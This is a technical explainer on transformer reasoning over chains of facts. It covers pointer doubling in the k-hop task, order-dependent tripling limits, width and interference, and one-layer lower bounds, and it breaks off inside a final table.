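A network for shuffled inputs therefore has to sort the tokens it collects, which linear reasoning doesn't require. In Tian and colleagues' construction, the feedforward network does this after each layer by giving every token at a position a slot based on its distance along the chain from the position's original token. To answer a three-step question, the output matrix then reads the slot three places after the query token, whatever route the answer took.

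### The k-hop task and pointer doubling

Sanford and colleagues arrived at the same kind of doubling from the theory of parallel computing. In their k-hop task, one hop from position i leads to the position right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token. This position, $f(i)$, is the largest $j \le i$ for which the token at $j-1$ equals the token at i. If no such j exists, the hop has no result. The task is to give, for every position, the token that k hops lead to.

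In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop from the last a leads to the b at position 7, so $f(12) = 7$, and the second leads to the c at position 5, so $f(7) = 5$. No c comes before position 5, so a third hop has no result.

The construction starts like an induction head. In the first layer, every position copies the token just before it. In the second layer, every position attends to the most recent position whose copied token matches its own token, and stores that position's number and token. Position 12 now holds the number 7 and the token b, and position 7 holds the number 5 and the token c.

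The number is a pointer, and from the third layer on, the lookups use only these pointers. In the third layer, position 12 reads the vector at position 7 and gets the number 5, which is a pointer that covers two hops. Every other position does the same with its own pointer. In the fourth layer, each position follows its two-hop pointer to a position that holds another two-hop pointer, and so gets a pointer that covers four hops. After layer ℓ, the pointer at position i leads to $f^{2^{\ell-2}}(i)$, the result of $2^{\ell-2}$ hops. In a talk on the paper, Sanford and colleagues say that every layer doubles the "reach" of the pointers.

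If k isn't a power of two, each position keeps a second pointer that adds up some of the doubled hops and skips others, depending on the binary digits of k. Since k is fixed in advance, the weights can encode which hops to add.

The theorem states that a transformer with one attention head per layer and constant width can solve the task with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a given L, the formula allows every k below $2^{L-1}$, so the largest is $2^{L-1}-1$. This is the limit that the propagation rules give for the chain task.

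However, the printed proof falls slightly short of the formula. For k = 3, the formula gives three layers. After the second layer, each position has a one-hop pointer. In the third, it follows this pointer to a position that also has a one-hop pointer, which makes two hops, and the second pointer can't supply a third. In general, the construction covers $2^{L-2}$ hops with L layers. It can handle every k up to that number if the second pointer starts with one hop and then uses the binary digits of k−1. The four-layer networks that Sanford and colleagues trained did well up to k = 4, which fits this smaller limit. The construction needs at most one more layer than the formula gives, so the number of layers still grows with the logarithm of k.

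The missing hops come from an overlap between the facts the query position has used and those it reads next. In the chain example, the query position has taken one step, to 2, and then reads a segment of two facts that begins with 2. In the k-hop construction, it reads from the position where its last hop ended. That position also holds two facts, its own and the next, but the query position has just used the first.

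Computer scientists have used this method, called pointer doubling or pointer jumping, since the 1970s to follow linked lists on parallel machines. Each element of a linked list stores the address of the next one. In every round, each element replaces its address with the one stored at the element it points to. After t rounds, an address points $2^t$ elements ahead, so a list of n elements takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The method takes on the order of $n \log_2 n$ operations in total, whereas a single walk along the list takes n. On a parallel machine, the program must also make all elements read before any of them writes, or some would read addresses already updated in that round. A transformer needs no such safeguard, because every lookup in a layer uses the preceding layer's vectors.

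The doubling also works with attention that needs less computation. Standard attention compares every position with every other, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) replaces these comparisons with an approximate search for the best-matching keys and proves that the number of layers needed for k hops still grows only with the logarithm of k. But its construction needs more heads and wider vectors as the input gets longer, whereas the one for standard attention has a single head and a fixed width.

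### Why a list of facts needs more than pointers

Hops in the k-hop task never lead to a later position, so the causal mask never blocks a pointer. The mask can block one in a list of facts, where the next fact needed may come later. Sanford and colleagues illustrate multi-step questions with a text that first gives people's professions, including that Helen is a doctor, and then says that John's mother is Helen. Finding the profession of John's mother means going back from the end of the text to the sentence about John, and then further back to the one about Helen. If the professions came last, the second step would go forward, and the k-hop rule would miss it.

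The two orders of the three-fact input show the same difference. In 3 4 2 3 1 2 1, three hops from the last token lead to 2, 3 and 4, so the k-hop task and the chain task have the same answers. In 1 2 2 3 3 4 1, the first hop leads to the 2 at position 2. The other 2 comes later, so there is no second hop, although the chain continues to 3 and 4.

Pointer doubling fails on this second input for the same reason. Position 2, where the fact 1→2 ends, would need a pointer to position 4, which the mask prevents it from reading. Only position 4 can connect the two facts, by extending its own segment backwards. That segment then begins with a token from elsewhere in the input.

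A pointer needs to record only where its hops end. That position's number fits into one coordinate if the coordinate has enough digits to count the positions. Sanford and colleagues let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length, so constant width is enough. In a shuffled list of facts, a position has to find the rest of its chain by matching a shared token rather than by looking up a number, and the token at which another segment will attach depends on the order of the facts. Under the propagation rules, each position therefore keeps every token it collects, and the number of tokens in its vector can double with each layer.

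## How the order of the facts raises the limit from doubling to tripling

With L layers, parallel reasoning covers at least $2^{L-1}-1$ steps, whatever the order of the facts. Some orders allow more. The smallest example has three layers, the query token 1 and the four facts 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5. In chain order, the input is

1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 1

and the query position gets to 4, three steps from the query token. With the same facts in a different order,

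2 3 4 5 3 4 1 2 1

it gets to 5, four steps away.

### Four steps in three layers

In both inputs, the facts end at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the query token is at position 9. In chain order, the positions fill up like this:

| After layer | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 | Position 9 (query token) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 1 | 0 |
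| 2 | 1→2 | 1→2→3 | 2→3→4 | 3→4→5 | 1→2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1→2 | 1→2→3 | 1→2→3→4 | 1→2→3→4→5 | 1→2→3→4 | 3 |

In the third layer, the query position matches on 2 and gains two steps from position 6. The token 5 is at position 8, but after the second layer that position holds only 3→4→5, which shares no token with 1→2. Position 8 collects the whole chain in the third layer, so the query position would need a fourth layer to read it.

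In the other order, the fact 3→4 comes after both of its neighbours on the chain:

| After layer | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 | Position 9 (query token) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2→3 | 4→5 | 3→4 | 1→2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2→3 | 4→5 | 2→3→4→5 | 1→2→3 | 1→2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2→3 | 4→5 | 2→3→4→5 | 1→2→3→4→5 | 1→2→3→4→5 | 4 |

In the second layer, position 6 shares the token 3 with position 2 and the token 4 with position 4. It receives the facts from both positions at once and, with its own, holds a chain of three facts. When the query position matches on the token 2 in the third layer, it gains three steps.

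The example also shows which orders work. After the second layer, the query position has got no further than 2. To reach 5 in the third, it has to read from a position that holds 5 together with 1 or 2, and so at least the facts 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5. A fact position starts the second layer with one fact and can add only facts that share a token with it. The only position that can end up with all three is therefore the one where 3→4 ends, and the causal mask lets it read the other two facts only if they come earlier. (A position with the first token of a fact starts the second layer with just that token, so it can gather two facts at most.)

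The third fact on the chain, counting from the query token, must come after the second and the fourth. The first fact can go anywhere. In a random order, each of the other three is equally likely to come last among them, so the condition holds for one order in three, or 8 of the 24 orders of four facts. Adding more facts to the input doesn't change this fraction. Trained three-layer networks answer four-step questions more accurately when the order meets the condition.

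### Why a segment can at most triple

The same thing can happen in every later layer. A position that holds a joined segment and can read the segments on both sides ends up with three times as many facts.

It can't do better than that. Suppose that after layer ℓ no position holds more than $t_\ell$ facts. Each position holds an unbroken stretch of the chain, and it receives only from positions that share a token with it. A sender's stretch therefore overlaps the receiver's by at least one token and extends past either end by at most $t_\ell$ facts. Additional senders don't help, because they overlap the receiver in the same way and the receiver has only two ends. So

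$$t_{\ell+1} \le 3t_\ell, \qquad t_\ell \le 3^{\ell-1}$$

The query position can extend its reach in each layer by at most the length of the longest segment, which gives

$$r_L \le 1 + 3 + 9 + \dots + 3^{L-2} = \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

For three layers, this gives the four steps of the example. Tian and colleagues prove the limit without the causal mask. The mask can only remove transfers, so the limit also holds with it. But the mask might have kept the reach well below this limit, because each join needs the middle segment to come last.

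### An order that reaches the limit

An order exists in which every join has its middle segment last. Number the facts along the chain from the query token, so that fact m leads from token m to token m+1. Let $B_k(i)$ be a block of $3^{k-1}$ consecutive facts that starts with fact i. A block of one is the fact itself. Each larger block consists of three smaller ones, in the order first third, last third, middle third:

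$$B_k(i) = B_{k-1}(i),\;\; B_{k-1}(i+2\cdot 3^{k-2}),\;\; B_{k-1}(i+3^{k-2})$$

The input then lists blocks of growing size, $B_1(1), B_2(2), B_3(5)$ and so on up to $B_{L-1}$, and ends with the query token. For four layers, this puts 13 facts in the order

1 | 2 4 3 | 5 7 6 11 13 12 8 10 9

where the bars separate the blocks. In the second layer, the position of fact 3 collects facts 2 to 4, which makes the second block the same as in the four-step example. In the third block, the positions of facts 6, 12 and 9 collect facts 5 to 7, 11 to 13 and 8 to 10. Fact 9 comes last, so in the third layer its position can read from the other two and collect all nine facts from 5 to 13.

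The query position takes its first step in the second layer. In the third, it reads facts 2 to 4 and reaches token 5. In the fourth, it matches on token 5 and reads the nine facts held at the position of fact 9, reaching token 14, thirteen steps from the start. With the facts in chain order, it would have reached token 8.

| Layers | Linear reasoning | Parallel reasoning, any order | Parallel reasoning, best order | Share of random orders that reach the best value |
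|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 1 in 243 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 40 | 1 in 387 million |
| 6 | 5 | 31 | 121 | about 1 in 5 × 10²⁷ |

The shares in the last column follow from the ordering condition. For thirteen steps in four layers, every join has to triple its segment. Fact 3 must come after facts 2 and 4, which is true in a third of the possible orders. Fact 6 must also come after facts 5 and 7, and fact 12 after facts 11 and 13, each of which is true in a third of the orders. Fact 9 must come last of the nine facts from 5 to 13, which is true in a ninth of the orders. These conditions are independent, so the share is 1 in 3 × 3 × 3 × 9, or 1 in 243.

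The best order is therefore very rare in a deep network, and the second-to-last column is a poor guide to what happens with shuffled facts. Some gain is common, though. With four layers, at least a third of random orders give more than seven steps. If the query position has four steps after the third layer, it gains at least four more in the fourth, because some position always holds the next four facts.

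Tripling instead of doubling removes only a few layers. A chain of 121 steps takes 122 layers with linear reasoning, eight with parallel reasoning in any order, and six in the best order. In both parallel cases, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and only the base of the logarithm differs.

In the k-hop task of Sanford and colleagues, tripling can't happen. Every hop leads to an earlier position, so a position can read the positions its own hops lead to, but not the later positions whose hops lead to it. It can therefore extend its path in only one direction. A list of facts in reverse chain order has the same property, and with the four facts in the order 4→5, 3→4, 2→3, 1→2, the query position again gets three steps in three layers. Chain order and reverse order are equally unfavourable, and the gain requires an order that goes back and forth along the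 chain.

### Tokens gathered and steps forward

Tian and colleagues put the limit on the number of steps between $O(2^{L-1})$ and $O(3^{L-1})$, where O notation ignores constant factors. The query position can gather up to $3^{L-1}$ tokens, but fewer than half of them lie ahead of the query token.

In the following input, the query token 5 is in the middle of a chain from 1 to 9:

1 2 3 4 2 3 4 5 5 6 6 7 8 9 7 8 5

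In the second layer, the position of 2→3 collects tokens 1 to 4, and the position of 7→8 collects tokens 6 to 9. The query position receives 4→5 and 5→6. In the third layer, the query position matches on 4 and 6 and gathers all nine ($3^2$) tokens. Only 6, 7, 8 and 9 count towards the reach, so the reach is four. In general, the query position holds its own token and up to $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ tokens on each side.

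The same input disproves an earlier guess about the maximum. Wang and colleagues suggested that the exponential growth in their simulation arises because a token can end up with $2^L$ different labels after L layers, one for each set of layers in which attention may have moved it. They concluded that the last position can hold at most $2^L$ tokens and $2^L$ places. For three layers that would be eight tokens, but the query position above gathers nine.

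The guess fails because a label records the layers in which a token moved, but not which side of the chain it came from. In the four-step example, position 6 receives the token 3 from position 2 and the token 5 from position 4 in the same layer. Both arrive with the label $W_2$, so they go into the same buffer.

Other kinds of matching don't raise the limit. Tian and colleagues proved that the extra matches in Wang and colleagues' original rules never extend the reach, and their proof applies to each input separately. The extra matches therefore don't help with an unfavourable order, and all the values in the table stay the same, including the shares of random orders.

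### A transformer that reaches the limit

The transformer that Tian and colleagues construct to carry out the rules has a causal mask and one attention head per layer.

It stores tokens with a shift matrix, R, in place of the random matrices of linear reasoning. Multiplying a vector by R moves every entry by one coordinate, and the entry that drops off one end reappears at the other. Shifting back restores the vector exactly, without the slight interference between random buffers. Each token starts as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the 1s of different tokens lie far apart. The empty coordinates between them serve as slots. (They make the vectors extremely wide.)

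After each layer, the vector at position i (from the second position on) has the form

$$x_i = \sum_r [b_r]\,R^{\,i\cdot 3^L + r}$$

where $b_r$ is the token r steps along the chain from the position's original token. For tokens behind the original token, r is negative. At position 6 of the four-step example, the original token is 4. After the second layer, the tokens 2, 3, 4 and 5 are therefore in the slots for r = −2, −1, 0 and 1. The slot gives a token's place on the chain whichever side it came from, which a label like $W_2$ could not do. The term $i\cdot 3^L$ gives each position a separate group of slots, so the contents of different positions don't overlap when attention adds them up.

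The first layer matches neighbouring places, as in linear reasoning. In the later layers, the query-key matrix is a sum of shifts that covers every possible distance between two copies of a token, so the score between a position and an earlier one is the number of tokens they share, regardless of where each position stores them. The first position is an exception because it has a special group of slots that keeps its score at 0 throughout.

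These scores are so small that a position sharing one token with the receiver, which scores 1, gets only about 2.7 times the weight of a position sharing none. The attention layer therefore passes on a mixture of everything that came before, and the feedforward network has to select the matches. It uses the weight of the first position as the reference for a non-match and removes everything with that weight. It then lines up the remaining segments at the tokens they share and writes the result into the receiver's own slots.

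In the third layer of the four-step example, the query position holds 1 in slot 0 and 2 in slot 1. It receives the segment 2→3→4→5 from position 6. Aligning the segment at the token 2 puts 5 in slot 4, which the output matrix reads for a four-step question. If the chain at the query position doesn't reach slot 4, that slot is empty and the network gives no answer.

### Why such a feedforward network exists

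Tian and colleagues use the universal approximation theorem from the late 1980s to prove that suitable weights exist for the feedforward networks, without writing the weights down. A feedforward network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as required. So they only need to show that each feedforward network's task is such a function.

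A fixed vocabulary and input length allow only finitely many inputs, and each input gives one ideal vector at every position and layer. Two inputs that need different results must not lead to the same vector after attention. This can't happen in the later layers, because softmax gives every earlier position a weight above zero and each position has its own slots. The mixture therefore preserves the full contents of every earlier position.

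The first layer is harder, because the tokens it mixes in all have the same shift. At a position where a fact ends, the feedforward network has to identify the preceding token, which it can do from the weights in the mixture. Multiplying a token's share of the mixture by the softmax denominator gives the number of times the token has occurred so far, plus $e-1$ if it is the preceding token. Since $e-1$ is about 1.718, the result is a whole number for every token except the preceding one.

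Different results therefore belong to different vectors. Tian and colleagues choose a region around each ideal vector where the result stays the same, and they make the regions small enough that those with different results don't overlap. The function is continuous on these regions, so the theorem applies. Each feedforward network only approximates the function, but its errors can be made small enough that the vectors in the next layer still fall into the correct regions.

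This function depends on the position, whereas an actual transformer uses the same feedforward weights at every position of a layer. One feedforward network per layer is still enough, because the position can be determined from the vector. In the later layers, the receiver's own contents come through both attention and the residual connection, so they are the only entries greater than 1, and they lie in the receiver's own slots.

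### A limit of the rules

The construction proves that a transformer made of standard parts can reach the limit. The transformer can take $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps when the facts come in the best order, and in any other order it takes as many steps as the rules allow.

It doesn't prove that L layers can never do more, and its own consistency argument suggests that they can. In the second layer, the mixture at the query position encodes the contents of every earlier position, which after the first layer include every fact in the input. By the same theorem, there is a different feedforward network that could use this mixture to follow the chain to its end, so two layers would be enough for any fixed number of steps. Tian and colleagues' network stops at the limit because they chose feedforward networks that join only matching segments.

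Sanford and colleagues point out this loophole for wide transformers in general. If the vectors are as wide as the input is long, one position can gather the whole input and its feedforward network can compute any function of it, so depth no longer brings an advantage. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a standard problem in parallel computing: telling whether n points form a single cycle or two cycles of half the size. Under a widely believed conjecture, the number of layers must grow with log n if the width grows no faster than n raised to a fixed power below 1. With a width proportional to n, two attention layers are enough, because they can put all n links of the graph into one vector and leave the rest to the feedforward network. Yehudai and colleagues see this as a sign that such lower bounds are brittle.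 The trick relies on the graph having few links, since the roughly n² links of a dense graph wouldn't fit into the vector. A chain would fit, because it has about as many facts as tokens.

The tripling limit therefore applies only to networks that join facts solely by matching tokens. Wang and colleagues said so when they introduced the rules, which assume vectors wide enough to keep all information separate and leave out the feedforward network. Leaving it out is more plausible for real networks than for the constructed one, because a feedforward network that follows a long chain by itself may need an enormous number of hidden units. But neither the rules nor the theorem limits that number.

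The existence proof also gives little information about how large the constructed network has to be. Its feedforward networks must give the right result for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 81 tokens and four facts, there are about 74 billion inputs that start from the beginning of the chain. The task has a regular structure, so a network much smaller than a table of all these cases may be able to do it, but the proof doesn't show that one can. The proof also assumes a fixed input length, so a longer input needs a new network.

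The argument does not show that training would find these weights, or any others that triple the segments. Trained networks do learn the simpler doubling in the k-hop task, but even there, Sanford and colleagues leave a theory of how they learn it as an open question.

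## Width: how many facts one vector can hold

Under the propagation rules, a position can keep everything it receives. But a position in a real transformer has only d coordinates, and parallel reasoning fills them faster than linear reasoning does, because the positions that hold the facts have to store whole segments.

### What each position has to store

In the input 1 2 2 3 3 4 1, linear reasoning leaves position 6 with $[3]W_1+[4]$ from the first layer to the last. In parallel reasoning, position 6 takes in everything that position 4 holds, so after the second layer it contains

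$$[3]W_1 + [4] + [2]W_1W_2 + [3]W_2$$

Counting each token with its label as one item, these are four items. The 3 appears twice because both facts contain it. When the facts are in chain order, the number of items at a fact position can double with every layer, reaching $2^\ell$ after layer ℓ, while in linear reasoning it stays at two.

Linear and parallel reasoning need the same room at the query position for the same number of steps. Each step adds one fact, which is two items, so after r steps the query position holds 2r+1 items, including the query token. However, the position it reads from in its last lookup holds two items in linear reasoning and r+1 items in parallel reasoning.

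In linear reasoning, once the query position has found the next token, the earlier ones are no longer needed and a feedforward network could delete them. A fact position can't discard tokens this way, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the query token and any part of its segment might matter later. It also has to keep the tokens in order, which means sorting them if the facts are shuffled.

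### How much the items disturb one another

The labels keep items apart only approximately. Wang and colleagues calculate the error for a vector $x = \sum_{i=1}^n a_iW_i$ that holds n items, where all entries of the tokens $a_i$ and the matrices $W_i$ are random with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Reading item i back gives

$$xW_i^\top = a_i + O\!\left(\sqrt{n/d}\right)$$

The error comes from the other items, each of which becomes a random vector whose coordinates have variance 1/d, where d is the width. With n items, these variances add up to about n/d, so the typical error is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For four items and a width of 400, that is $\sqrt{4/400} = 0.1$.

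The network can tolerate this error in each coordinate, even though the coordinates of $a_i$ are typically only 0.05 in size, because it only has to recognise the token. It does this by taking the dot product of the result with every token vector in the vocabulary. The correct token scores about 1, give or take 0.1, and the best of 80 wrong tokens typically scores less than 0.3. At a width of 64, the best wrong token would score about 0.7 and the correct one would vary by 0.25, so mix-ups would be common.

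Matching two positions is harder than reading one, because both vectors contain other items. If each holds n items, the score includes the product of every item in one with every item in the other. The $n^2$ unwanted products are each about $1/\sqrt d$ in size and have random signs, so together they change the score by about $n/\sqrt d$, or 0.2 in the example. If the vectors hold n and m items, the change is about $\sqrt{nm/d}$.

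The calculation assumes random matrices, and training may produce better ones. With 81 tokens in use, four buffers of 81 coordinates each would fit into 324 coordinates without interference. The limits on a trained network may also be tighter than its width suggests. In the two-step network that Wang and colleagues trained, the vectors had 400 coordinates, but everything that attention moved had to pass through only 64.

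### Plenty of labels, little room

The network doesn't run out of labels. A token's label is the product of the matrices of the layers in which attention moved it, or $I$ if it never moved, so three layers allow eight labels:

$$I,\; W_1,\; W_2,\; W_3,\; W_1W_2,\; W_1W_3,\; W_2W_3,\; W_1W_2W_3$$

In general, L layers allow up to $2^L$ buffers. Each matrix product works as a separate buffer because multiplying two random matrices of this kind gives another whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/d. The additional buffers require no extra parameters.

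Adding layers doesn't increase the number of items a vector can hold. Ten layers provide 1,024 labels, but if a vector of width 400 held one item under each label, the read-out error would be 1.6, which is larger than the correct token's score.

### Accuracy at different widths

Tian and colleagues trained three-layer networks of different widths on three-step questions, which are one step too long for linear reasoning in three layers. There were 1.2 million examples, and each input had ten facts and a query token. As in the earlier experiments, the test questions used facts that did not appear in training. The last column of the table applies the formula for match errors to the final lookup of the hand-built scheme, in which a query position with three items reads from a fact position with four.

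| Width | Test accuracy | Estimated error in the match score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 9.6% | 0.43 |
| 128 | 11.9% | 0.31 |
| 256 | 72.2% | 0.22 |
| 512 | 99.6% | 0.15 |
| 1,024 | 99.6% | 0.11 |

A chain of ten facts contains 11 different tokens, so choosing one at random would be right about 9% of the time. The two narrowest networks did little better than that.

The estimated error falls gradually, while the accuracy jumps between widths 128 and 512. Some of this jump is expected, because a lookup fails only when a wrong position scores higher than the correct one. With 20 wrong positions, the highest wrong score would typically be about 0.6 at width 128 and 0.3 at width 512, against about 1 for the correct position. Most lookups at width 128 would still succeed, so interference alone doesn't explain an accuracy close to guessing. The narrow networks probably never learned the scheme.

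Increasing the width also added weights to the network, as well as room for storage. Tian and colleagues set the size of the query and key vectors equal to the width and kept the hidden layer of the feedforward networks at 1,200 units, so going from 128 to 512 coordinates multiplied the number of weights in the layers by about six. A network with more weights is often easier to train, regardless of how much it has to store.

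### One more layer instead of more width

A four-layer network has enough layers to take the three steps one at a time. Tian and colleagues trained one with a width of 128 on three-step questions, and its accuracy quickly approached 100%. The three-layer network with the same width, input length, batch size and learning rate got 11.9%, even though it trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the four-layer network trained for only 500.

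With this training method, adding a fourth layer achieved what otherwise took between two and four times the width. Tian and colleagues take the result as support for their guess that linear reasoning needs much less width than parallel reasoning. It fits that guess, but four layers allow linear reasoning without forcing the network to use it, and the experiment doesn't establish which scheme the network learned. The three-layer network failed at width 128, but it might succeed with weights that training didn't find.

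Sorting the shuffled segments, which only parallel reasoning requires, is a more likely source of the difficulty here than storage. The formula for match errors gives nearly equal errors at width 128, 0.28 for linear reasoning and 0.31 for parallel. In the last lookup of linear reasoning, a query position with five items reads from a fact position with two, which gives ten unwanted products. In parallel reasoning, the counts are three and four, which gives twelve.

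Storage should matter more for longer chains. With r steps, the last lookup produces 4r−2 unwanted products in linear reasoning and r(r+1) in parallel reasoning, or 58 and 240 for 15 steps. If a width of 512 is enough for three parallel steps, keeping the error at the same level would take a width of about 2,400 for seven steps and about 10,000 for fifteen. This is an extrapolation from random matrices, and nobody has tested it on the chain task. Wang and colleagues likewise expect width to limit large language models, whose vectors they describe as far too narrow to keep everything in separate buffers.

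In their k-hop task, Sanford and colleagues also doubled the width from 128 to 256, along with the number of attention heads. This improved accuracy about as much as adding a layer, but adding a layer takes far fewer parameters. Five layers of width 128 have 1.0 million parameters, while four layers of width 256 have 3.2 million. Both widths exceed the input length of 100 tokens. Sanford and colleagues note that the vector at one position may therefore have held much of the input, leaving the feedforward network to do the computation. They used such wide vectors to make training easier, although their theorem requires only a small constant width.

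### The constructed transformer is far wider than necessary

The transformer that Tian and colleagues constructed to reach the tripling limit avoids interference completely by giving every possible item its own coordinate. Each token of the vocabulary needs a stretch of at least

$$2(n+1)(3^L+1)$$

coordinates, where n is the length of the input. The stretch has to cover every position that might hold the token and every distance along the chain at which it might be stored, with enough empty space that shifted copies never collide. For three layers and 21 input tokens, this comes to 2 · 22 · 28 = 1,232 coordinates. A vocabulary of 81 tokens then takes about 100,000, roughly 200 times the 512 coordinates that were enough in training. Each further layer almost triples the width.

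A construction shows that some width is sufficient, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. This one is wasteful because a position holds at most ten tokens after three layers, so nearly all of its 100,000 coordinates are zero.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how far such a vector can shrink. Suppose there are m possible items, of which at most k are present at once. If the network reads each item with a single dot product and the error must stay below a fixed limit for every possible combination, a width proportional to

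$$k^2 \log m$$

is enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that hardly any less will do. The proof of sufficiency picks m directions at random. In a wide enough space, the dot product of any two of them is smaller than the permitted error divided by k, so even if all k disturbances point the same way, their sum stays within the limit. More complicated methods of reading need a width proportional only to $k\log(m/k)$.

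With ten items out of 100,000, the first expression gives about 1,150 and the second about 90, before constant factors. If each error must stay below one half, the constants in the proof raise the first figure to about 18,000, which is still less than a fifth of the constructed width. The guarantee also covers the worst combination of items. In a typical combination, the disturbances partly cancel, so the error in Wang and colleagues' calculation grows only with the square root of the number of items.

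The constructed network couldn't use such compressed vectors without sharper attention, because its feedforward networks need the separate coordinates to take apart the mixture that its weak attention passes on.

In the k-hop task, the network stores pointers instead of segments. Sanford and colleagues encode position i in an input of N tokens as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(2\pi i/N)$ and $\sin(2\pi i/N)$. Two coordinates are enough for a lookup however long the input is, but longer inputs require more numerical precision. With 100 tokens, the correct position outscores its neighbours by only 0.002, so the network has to compute with enough digits to preserve that difference and scale the scores up by a large factor.

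Proving that a certain width is necessary requires ruling out every narrower network. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) does this for a related task, where a network with L layers must apply L functions one after another. The network fails if the number of heads, times the width, times the number of bits per coordinate, is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the input length. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it is extremely weak. For three layers with one head, 512 coordinates and 16 bits, it applies only to inputs of more than $10^{16{,}000}$ tokens. Such proofs are currently far from showing that the trained networks needed a width between 128 and 512, the range where they went from failure to success.

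### Storing tokens and being able to use them

Even the narrowest network had vectors with more than enough bits to hold the whole input. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that, in a language model, a vector of 2,048 coordinates with 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. In the chain task, each token is one of only 81 and takes 6.3 bits, so the whole input of 21 tokens takes 133 bits. A vector of width 64 holds 1,024 bits at the same precision, yet the network of that width could only guess.

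Language models can, in a sense, use a good part of this capacity. In a cramming experiment, the model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts a single input vector until the model reproduces a given text from it. Earlier experiments counted a text as reproduced if 99% of its tokens were correct. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that the remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, and that the rest of the text is then usually lost when the model has to continue from its own output. They therefore lengthened the text one token at a time and required every token to be correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens of a book from one vector.

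The vector contributed only about 4,400 bits to this, or three per token, because the model can predict much of an ordinary text by itself, which it can't do with shuffled facts about arbitrary tokens.

The vector also didn't help the model with other tasks. When Tarasov and colleagues placed it in front of the original text, the model did worse on multiple-choice questions than with the text alone, and it failed almost completely when it had to write out its answers. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting the text and doesn't store content that the model can use flexibly. How much text a vector can restore also depends on the network that reads it. When they cut models down to their first few layers, the capacity rose with the number of layers they kept.

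A joined segment has to meet a stricter standard. One layer must compute its vector from whatever facts the input contains, without thousands of rounds of optimisation for that input, and the next layer must find the right token in that vector with a single lookup.

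## What a single layer can do alone, and how many layers longer chains need

A joined segment is useful only if a later layer reads it. A one-layer network has no later layer, so each of its lookups has to start from the original input tokens. It therefore can't follow a chain fact by fact and can reach the answer only in less efficient ways, such as copying most of the input into one vector.

### Why one layer struggles to join two facts

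Suppose a text names the mother of each of n people, then gives the profession of each mother, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, calculate how much information a single layer would need to answer this. At the token "John", an attention head computes

$$y = \frac{\sum_j r_j\, V x_j}{\sum_j r_j}$$

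where $r_j$ is the exponential of John's score with token j. The sentences about professions contribute one part of the numerator and one part of the denominator. Both parts can depend on John and on the professions, but not on who John's mother is, because that information is in a different sentence. The layer therefore has to collect the professions without knowing which one it needs.

If each head delivers d coordinates with p bits each, the profession sentences can contribute at most (d+1)p bits per head, or H(d+1)p bits across H heads. A list of n professions, each chosen from n possibilities, takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If H(d+1)p is smaller than this, two different lists must produce the same numbers. The layer then gives the same answer for both lists, which is wrong for one of them if John's mother has a different profession in each.

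For one head with 512 coordinates of 16 bits, the limit is 8,208 bits. A list of 1,000 professions takes 9,966 bits, so the theorem gives an error rate of at least 6% on random lists. With 10,000 professions, the error rate is at least 31%.

The bound holds for a feedforward network of any size, and would hold even if each sentence were a single token. A second layer removes the difficulty because the position of "John" now holds "Helen", so it can attend to the sentence about Helen and retrieve a single profession, which takes only $\log_2 n$ bits. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper transformers share the weakness, but their proof applies only when the attention scores don't yet reflect the first lookup.

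### More heads in the same layer

The limit of Peng and colleagues weakens as the vectors get wider. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves a limit that holds at any width and numerical precision, but it leaves out the feedforward network. In this setting, one attention layer with h heads can't solve the k-hop task of Sanford and colleagues when k = h + 1.

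Their proof starts from parity, the question of whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose the network answers 1 if a certain score is negative and 0 otherwise. With k heads, this score is a sum of k fractions, one per head:

$$\Delta = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{s_j}{d_j}$$

Each numerator $s_j$ and each denominator $d_j$ is a sum over the input positions, and each term depends on a single token and so on a single bit.

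The simplest case is one head and two bits. The denominator is positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters, and it has the form $s(x,y) = c + a(x) + b(y)$. For any such function,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

Because 00 and 11 contain an even number of ones, parity requires the left side to be zero or positive. It also requires the right side to be negative, and no choice of weights can satisfy both requirements.

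With k heads, multiplying the score by all the denominators turns it into a sum of products with k factors each. Each product depends on at most k bits, so if the input has k+1 bits or more, every product leaves out at least one. We then add up this score over all possible inputs, with a plus sign where the number of ones is even and a minus sign where it is odd. Flipping a bit that a product leaves out reverses the sign but doesn't change the product, so the terms cancel in pairs and the total is 0. A network that computed parity correctly would give a positive total.

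To transfer this limit to chains, Rajaraman and colleagues write the bits as a text in which following the hops computes their parity. For two bits x and y, the text has seven tokens:

| x | y | Text | After one hop | After two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
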